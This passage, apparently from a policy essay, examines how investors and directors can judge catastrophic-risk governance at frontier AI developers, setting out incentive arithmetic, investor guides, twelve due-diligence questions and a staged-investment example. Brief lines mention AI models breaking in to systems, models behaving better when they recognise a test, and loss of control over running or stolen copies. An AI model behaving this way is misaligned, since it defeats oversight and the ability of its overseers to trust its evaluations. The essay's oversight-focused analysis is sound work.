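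Delay, on the other hand, costs shareholders money immediately. Customers may move to a rival and not return. A fund manager whose performance is judged each year bears the full cost of a three-month delay, but may have sold the shares long before the disaster it prevented would have happened. Even a conscientious investor can prefer the dangerous launch if they weigh only the returns to their own clients.

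A developer's shareholders have a strong financial reason for caution. In a simple model, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which profits grow. If that gap is 4 percentage points, a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event that destroys the company widens it to about 5, which cuts the share's value by a fifth. Long-term owners of a company worth $1 trillion should therefore be willing to give up as much as $200 billion to remove that risk. They may not act this way, because nobody can measure the risk.

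Widely diversified investors have a stronger reason than others to care about catastrophic risk. A pension scheme that owns part of every large company cannot escape a catastrophe by selling its stake in one developer, because the damage would also reach its banks, airlines, shops and property. If a careful developer loses customers to a rival, the scheme probably owns part of the rival too and recovers some of the loss. Law professor Madison Condon used this reasoning in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) to explain why large fund managers might want oil companies to cut emissions even at some cost to those companies' profits. It seems to apply at least as well to AI, where one developer's accident could damage the whole economy in days.

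An invented example shows how much these owners' interests could differ. A developer worth $1 trillion can cut the chance that its new model causes a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent by delaying the launch. The catastrophe would destroy the developer, take $12 trillion off the value of other companies and do $40 trillion of harm in total, including deaths and injuries.

| Whose losses count | Loss in a catastrophe | Most they should pay for the delay |
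|---|---|---|
| Owners of the developer alone | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| Owners of every listed company | $13 trillion | $65 billion |
| Everyone | $40 trillion | $200 billion |

The last column is half of one per cent of the loss. If the delay costs $10 billion, people who own only the developer should want to launch, while diversified owners and the public should want to wait. If it costs $100 billion, only the public should want to wait. Diversified owners therefore protect the public interest better than concentrated ones do, but imperfectly, because they count damage to companies and not to people.

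The Covid-19 pandemic shows how much investors' losses can differ from the harm to people. US share prices fell by about a third in early 2020, then reached a new record in August, while the virus went on to kill millions. An investor who cared only about a diversified portfolio could have treated the pandemic as a bad few months. An engineered pandemic that mostly killed retired people might have a similar effect on markets.

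Fund managers also have much weaker incentives than the savers they represent. If a manager holds 5 per cent of every company for its clients and persuades the developer to accept the delay, the clients' share of the $65 billion saved is about $3.25 billion. At a yearly fee of 0.03 per cent, the manager earns less than $1 million a year from that gain, which may not cover one AI specialist with a small staff. Rival funds' clients benefit without paying for the work. These weak incentives may explain much of index funds' silence on catastrophic risk, even though their savers have good reason to want them to speak.

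Founder control replaces these investors with people whose wealth is concentrated in the company. At the closing price on 20 November, each Anthropic founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion. The founders have committed to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain from a fast launch. They still have a financial incentive, since a higher share price would give them more to donate to causes they care about. Because they founded the company to make AI safe, they may accept a costly delay that a diversified fund would reject, but nobody can infer that from the size or structure of their holdings.

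Public benefit status could help by giving directors legal room to choose the delay. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are better placed than most to pass that test because, under the structure described in Anthropic's October filing, they are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They should lose no money if a delay costs shareholders $10 billion.

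## Questions for directors and investors to ask

Investors seldom ask about catastrophic risk, even when they have good reasons to want a careful developer. In September 2026, after people at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, Peck asked financial analysts whether investors cared (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Naveen Sarma of S&P answered "No" and said the question did not necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the fear might even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

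A few investors did raise safety concerns. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, cited such concerns when it asked Anthropic to postpone its listing, according to *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. On 10 November, nine days before Anthropic listed, SOC also published a letter urging prospective shareholders to be cautious.

### What investors' checklists cover

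Several published guides can help investors ask about AI. One is *Achieving effective AI governance* by Railpen, which manages more than £34 billion in pension assets for British railway workers. Its framework has eight indicators, such as board oversight and public reporting. Where AI matters most to a company, Railpen expects an AI expert on the board, a dedicated budget for managing AI risks, and audits. The guide describes ten kinds of risk, including bias, privacy, copyright and water use, and warns that chatbots can help unskilled people carry out complex cyberattacks. But it covers only short- and medium-term risks because Railpen considers the long-term ones "virtually unknown".

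The International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN) is an investor-led body whose members manage around $70 trillion. Its engagement guide, in Neervoort and Rang's *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests ten questions to ask companies. One is whether the company has found any bias or privacy problems, and two concern the effect on its workforce. The guide's nearest reference to catastrophe is a mention of malfunctioning machines that endanger human life.

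The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), written with a Canadian pension manager, covers similar risks and adds two examples. UBS Asset Management expects companies to have procedures for quickly shutting down an AI system if something unexpected happens. Radical Ventures, a venture capital fund, includes a clause in its term sheets (outlines of a proposed investment) that commits the company to work with the fund on responsible AI guidelines. This shows that investors can put AI conditions into a contract, but guidelines are only a stated policy, the weakest kind of evidence in the earlier ranking.

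UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a University of Tennessee checklist from July 2026, is mainly meant to expose start-ups that exaggerate their technology. It opens with three questions for a 15-minute call: whether the company can give a live, unscripted demonstration, what its gross margin is, and what its three biggest customers do with the product every day. Later questions cover who can access the model's weights and how long the company takes to detect and respond to a failure. The word "catastrophic" appears only in a warning about AI agents whose actions nobody can reverse.

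The research firm PitchBook scores companies instead. In June, its report *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026) gave the company 8.0 out of 10 for "governance optionality", which measures whether a company's structure speeds or slows its path to the stock market, according to Morningstar's *Which of the 3 Giant AI IPOs Should You Buy?*. Rolfes was unsure whether the founders would get extra votes and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. Governance made up a fifth of Anthropic's overall score of 8.2. With a zero for governance, Anthropic would still have scored 6.6, well above OpenAI's 4.8.

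| Guide or score | Main subjects | Closest it comes to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Railpen | Oversight, bias, privacy, reporting | Cyberattacks and physical safety |
| ICGN | Board knowledge, bias, privacy, workforce | Machines that endanger life |
| World Economic Forum | Principles, bias, privacy, legal risk | Malicious use and shutdown procedures |
| UT Ventures | Genuine technology, margins, customers, security | Agents' irreversible actions |
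| PitchBook | Voting control and readiness to list | None |

None of the five includes a direct question about whether a model could help someone kill large numbers of people, or whether its developer could lose control of it, partly because most are meant for any company that uses AI. A bank that approves loans by algorithm is far more likely to discriminate than to help a terrorist. Abrams, who works for the PRI, a network of responsible investors, cites a finding that only about 8 per cent of more than 3,000 US-listed companies disclose any board oversight of AI. A question about oversight can therefore still distinguish between ordinary companies, but nearly all frontier developers can give some answer to it.

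In October 2026 a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion in assets set out joint expectations on AI governance, including board oversight and evidence that companies carry out their policies. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, welcomes the statement but says it avoids the questions that divide investors. At a large investor conference that month, Caldecott heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what they should contain. He proposes that investors first settle their own views on fifteen issues, including whether AI progress should slow and whether developers should submit to independent audits. This is a sensible first step, because an investor with no view on audits won't know how to respond when a company refuses one.

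### Calvello's case for ordinary due diligence

Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant and a trustee of a police pension fund, argued in a 2026 column for Institutional Investor that asset owners such as pension funds already know how to examine risks they cannot see. When they lend, they demand audited accounts, and covenants that let them act if the borrower's finances deteriorate. Before trusting a fund that trades by computer model, they check how the model would have done on past data and who can switch it off. They also ask suppliers for evidence of defences against hackers.

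Calvello says frontier AI safety deserves the same treatment because it is now a foreseeable financial risk to investors. His main evidence is the July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He separates this risk from bias and privacy, which investors already cover under "responsible AI", and concludes that trustees who fail to ask about it may be breaching their duty to savers.

His argument does not require trustees to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Mark Malek, an investment chief at Siebert, told Peck that he worried far less about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update. Malek could ask many of Calvello's questions because of such failures alone, since a company that can't quickly switch off a faulty model is exposed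 to both operational failure and catastrophe.

The claim about trustees' duty is less certain. Courts tend to judge trustees by whether they followed a careful process, and often by what other prudent trustees would have done. Few trustees ask about frontier AI, so a lawsuit against one who didn't would probably be hard to win, though it would get easier if more trustees asked.

Credit analysis is a better model for gathering evidence about catastrophic AI risk than for pricing it. If a bank has 1,000 similar loans, 2 per cent of borrowers default each year, and it loses half its money on each default, it can cover its losses by charging an extra 1 per cent in interest. But the bank knows the default rate from long experience, which nobody has with AI catastrophes.

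Pricing a risk also doesn't reduce it. An investor who buys an AI company's shares at a discount because of the danger may get a fair deal, but everyone else faces the same danger as before. Calvello wants investors to price frontier risk as they price credit. Lenders also use covenants, which would be more useful here because they can change what the company does. A covenant needs a trigger that both sides can observe, such as a debt ratio, and no one can calculate in the same way whether a model is too dangerous. An investor's conditions should therefore concern events that are easy to verify, such as filling a post or holding a drill by a certain date.

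An AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas past share prices do not change when somebody tests a trading strategy on them. Trading is a closer comparison when it comes to shutting a system down. On 1 August 2012 a faulty update at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The company lost about $460 million in 45 minutes while its staff struggled to find the fault and stop the orders. An AI developer could have the same trouble shutting down a model running in thousands of customers' systems, and would have no way to shut down a stolen copy.

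Cyber risk is the closest of the three to catastrophic AI risk. In both fields, investors can ask for simulated attacks, response times and an outsider's findings. But a hacked company suffers much of the damage itself, which gives it a reason to pay for good defences, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders. Calvello suggests asking what a fund would lose if a company's AI harmed a third party, but the answer would include only harm that led to legal claims against the company or lost it customers.

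His best question is whether anyone holds defined authority to halt deployment, and whether that person has ever used it. The second part goes further than the five guides do, because a company can answer it only by citing an actual event.

### Twelve questions

The answer to each of the twelve questions below should be a date, a record or a demonstration instead of a policy. The list starts with who has the power to stop something.

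| Question on authority | What to request | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model tonight? | A live suspension of a test copy, at a time the investor picks | "The leadership team would meet" | The person on call suspends every running copy within 30 minutes |
| Who can stop a release that the chief executive wants, and when did they last use that power? | The written list of who approves what, and minutes on the last three releases | "The board has ultimate authority" | A named body saw the results before each launch and once sent a model back |

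The live suspension adapts UT Ventures' unscripted demonstration by having the company show that someone can stop the product, instead of showing that it works. The investor should ask who is on duty and call that person, preferably late in the evening. Using a test copy avoids interrupting paying customers. The test copy should run everywhere a real model would, including on cloud partners' systems, because staff are most likely to forget the copies there.

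| Question on process | What to request | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did a safety finding last delay a release? | The test result, the decision, and the old and new launch dates | "Safety is part of every launch" | A named model, the days lost, and a result dated before the decision |
| How long did the worst result on the last model take to reach the person who decided? | A timeline taken directly from the testing system | "It was in the quarterly report" | Two days, and a week before the decision |
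| What result would stop the next model? | A test plan written before the tests | "We would weigh all the evidence" | A score, who set it and who can change it |

The order of the dates matters most in the first of these. If the company moved the launch before it had the test result, something else caused the delay. A young developer with two fairly harmless models may honestly answer that safety has never delayed anything. The investor can then ask which recommendation from safety staff managers most recently rejected, and why.

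Asking a company to name a test score at which it would stop can be unfair, because specialists disagree about what test results mean. A reasonable alternative is a score at which the model automatically goes to an outside expert. The company should still write that score down before seeing the results.

| Question on staff | What to request | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safety posts are vacant, and since when? | An organisation chart with start dates, and a list of leavers over two years | The total headcount | Every gap, who is covering it and when the company expects to fill it |
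| How often did safety staff ask for more time last year, and how often did they get it? | The requests, and private talks with two staff the investor chooses | "Nobody needed to ask" | Nine requests, six granted, and reasons for the three refusals |

In the private talks, the investor can ask each person what happened the last time they disagreed with a manager about safety. The company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering. In a team of six, managers could easily guess who said what, so the investor should not repeat details that identify someone.

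| Question on incidents | What to request | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong in the last unannounced drill? | The drill report, with times | "It went smoothly" | Two failures, their fixes, and better times in a repeat drill |
| What share of planted incidents did monitoring catch? | The latest results, with the number planted | "We have had no incidents" | 34 out of 40, and an explanation of the six misses |
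| Who pays if a model harms outsiders? | The insurance policies, including their exclusions | "We are fully insured" | The limits, the exclusions and an estimate of the losses nobody would cover |

Investors have practical as well as moral reasons to ask about an AI company's insurance. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. If an insurer inspected the company's controls before agreeing to cover it, investors should also ask for the inspection report.

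| Question on outside checks | What to request | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which audit findings are overdue? | Every open finding, with its owner, original deadline and extensions | "Everything is in progress" | Three findings, the reasons, and the date the board discussed them |
| What has the company refused to show its outside evaluator? | The evaluator's contract and a log of refused requests | The evaluator's name | Two refusals with reasons, and the evaluator confirms the list |

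Original deadlines matter because managers can reduce the number of overdue audit findings to zero by extending the deadline for every late one. Having no findings overdue by their original deadlines isn't always a good sign either, since the auditors may have looked only at easy things.

### Where the questions belong and who can get answers

Investors usually divide due diligence into files and give each to a specialist. The twelve questions fit into a fund's existing files, so a lawyer, a security consultant and an insurance broker can each take a few. This is cheaper than opening a separate file on AI safety, and the answers are less likely to go to a junior analyst whom nobody consults. But one person should read all the answers together, because a gap in the staff file can make a promise in the operational file worthless.

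Directors can normally obtain everything in the table because they have a broad right to see company records, but they have to know what to request. Private investors and public shareholders can usually get less.

| Question | File | Private investor | Public shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model | Operational | By negotiation | A written description at best |
| Stopping the chief executive's release | Legal | Usually | The charter, and some minutes if they have credible grounds for suspicion |
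| Last safety delay | Operational | By negotiation | Delays that the company announces |
| Time to reach the decision-maker | Operational | By negotiation | Rarely |
| Result that would stop a model | Regulatory | By negotiation | Whatever the published framework contains |
| Vacant posts | Key staff | Usually | Senior posts, through job advertisements |
| Requests for more time | Key staff | By negotiation, though private talks are harder to get | No |
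| Last drill | Cyber | By negotiation | Only if the company publishes it |
| Planted incidents | Cyber | By negotiation | Only if the company publishes them |
| Insurance | Insurance | Usually | General warnings in company filings |
| Overdue audit findings | Regulatory | By negotiation | No |
| Refusals to evaluators | Regulatory | By negotiation | The evaluator's public report, if there is one |

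Some questions could go in more than one file. The stopping result is in the regulatory file because California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks, but an operational specialist would be better at judging whether staff could apply it.

### A $500 million decision

An investment of $500 million would buy about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Hiscott and Hendrycks give for its listing. That stake is too small to win any conditions. Suppose instead that a pension fund is considering investing the same amount in a smaller, private developer that is raising $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. The fund would supply a tenth of the money and own 1 per cent of the company.

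The developer has a good safety framework, with clear thresholds and a promise to test every model, but it has had no head of safety for seven months and has never held a drill. The fund asks all twelve questions, and six of the answers affect its decision.

| Subject | First answer | What the fund finds when it follows up |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model | The framework gives this power to the head of safety | The post is vacant, and the head of product is covering it |
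| Last safety delay | Three weeks, for the spring model | The company moved the date a week before the worrying test result, because it was short of chips |
| Time to reach the decision-maker | Two days | The testing system confirms it |
| Vacant posts | "We are recruiting" | Two candidates declined because the job reports to the head of product |
| Last drill | None, but there is a written plan | Two of the six telephone numbers in the plan belong to people who have left |
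| Overdue audit findings | One minor item | The company has no complete list of where its models run, and the finding is five months late |

The framework is accurate about who has authority, but the person using that authority now earns a bonus for launching on time. The chief executive may sincerely remember the spring delay as a safety decision. One answer is reassuring, because the worst test result reached the company's leaders quickly. The developer therefore seems able to notice a danger, but the fund has little reason to believe the developer would act on it.

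The fund could decline, but the developer would probably replace a tenth of the money within weeks and change nothing. It could also invest the full amount and hope that the developer fills the post. It decides to offer the money in stages.

| Stage | What the developer must do | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before closing | Give an interim officer outside the product team written power to suspend models, and demonstrate it | None |
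| At closing | Repeat in the contract its main answers to the fund | $150 million |
| Within 90 days | Hold an unannounced drill with an outside observer, give the fund the full report, and finish the list of running models | $150 million |
| Within six months | Appoint a head of safety who reports to the chief executive and can go directly to the board, and hold a second drill | $200 million |

The second payment depends on holding the drill and sharing the report, not on the result. If $150 million depended on a fast time, managers would have a strong reason to warn the staff on duty. The fund then couldn't trust a fast time, and it would find an honest report of a poor result more useful.

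In the demonstration before closing, the interim officer suspends the main copy in nine minutes. Another copy, at a cloud partner, keeps running for three hours because nobody knew it was there. So the "minor" audit finding turns out to be the most serious problem the fund has found. The developer locates the remaining copies, repeats the demonstration a week later and suspends them all in 24 minutes.

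The remaining disagreement is about the developer's next model, which it plans to release in four months, possibly before the new head of safety arrives. The fund asks it to wait, but the developer refuses to let a 1 per cent shareholder influence its launch dates. They agree that the interim officer must approve the release in writing and that any objection must go to the whole board.

The fund signs and pays the first $150 million. A more cautious fund could reasonably have declined, because an interim officer may find it hard to oppose a launch. This fund would have declined too if the developer had refused the demonstration, which cost almost nothing and revealed no secrets.

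The conditions protect the fund better than the public. If the developer breaks its promises, the fund can withhold the remaining $350 million, but that is only 7 per cent of what the developer is raising. The conditions would have more force if other investors adopted them. If investors supplying 40 per cent of the round staged their payments the same way, the developer would stand to lose $1.4 billion.

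### Rehearsed answers, secrets and cost

If these questions became common, companies would prepare for them. Some preparation would be useful, such as holding a first drill because investors keep asking about drills. But polished answers would become weaker evidence. Investors can make rehearsal harder by choosing which releases to ask about, whom to interview and when, and by asking two people the same question separately. If the head of safety and the head of product give different dates for the last release delay, the investor can look into why.

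Developers also have real secrets, such as weaknesses they have not yet fixed. They can answer most of the twelve questions with only times, names and counts, which are less sensitive. Where the details matter, a specialist who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read the document at the company's office and tell the fund only whether it supports the company's answer. The fund then has to trust the specialist, so it should choose and pay that person itself.

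Investors' own knowledge is a harder limit. Railpen admits that the people who do this work for investors will rarely be AI experts, though they know a lot about governance. They can see that a post is vacant or that a finding is late, but they can't tell whether a test for biological weapons is hard enough. A company could therefore give strong answers to all twelve questions and still be measuring the wrong thing. Investors also need an evaluator's technical judgement, and when evaluators disagree with the company, investors should ask both why.

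If the specialists in the $500 million example cost $300,000, their fee would be 0.06 per cent of the investment. For a small fund investing $2 million, the same fee would equal 15 per cent. Sixty small funds could pay $5,000 each if the developer agreed to one joint inquiry. A small fund that invests through a manager can also ask which of the twelve questions the manager put to the company and what the manager did about the answers. The World Economic Forum's playbook includes a similar but gentler set of questions for managers.

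Directors and investors should also decide beforehand how to respond to a bad answer. A director can ask the board to delay a release or commission an outside inquiry, and can have an objection recorded in the minutes. A private investor can withhold money or ask the company to repeat its answers in the contract as warranties, which are statements the investor can sue over if they prove false. The company's lawyers usually attach a list of exceptions before the company signs. The company may be more candid in this list than anywhere else in the process, because leaving something out could be expensive.

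Public shareholders have fewer remedies. Railpen may vote against the director responsible for AI when it finds both serious harm and poor governance, but at a company its founders control, that vote is mostly a public signal. Shareholders can still ask the same question at every annual meeting and publish the reply. If one year a company names the last model it delayed for safety reasons, and the next year it declines to answer, they can ask what has changed.
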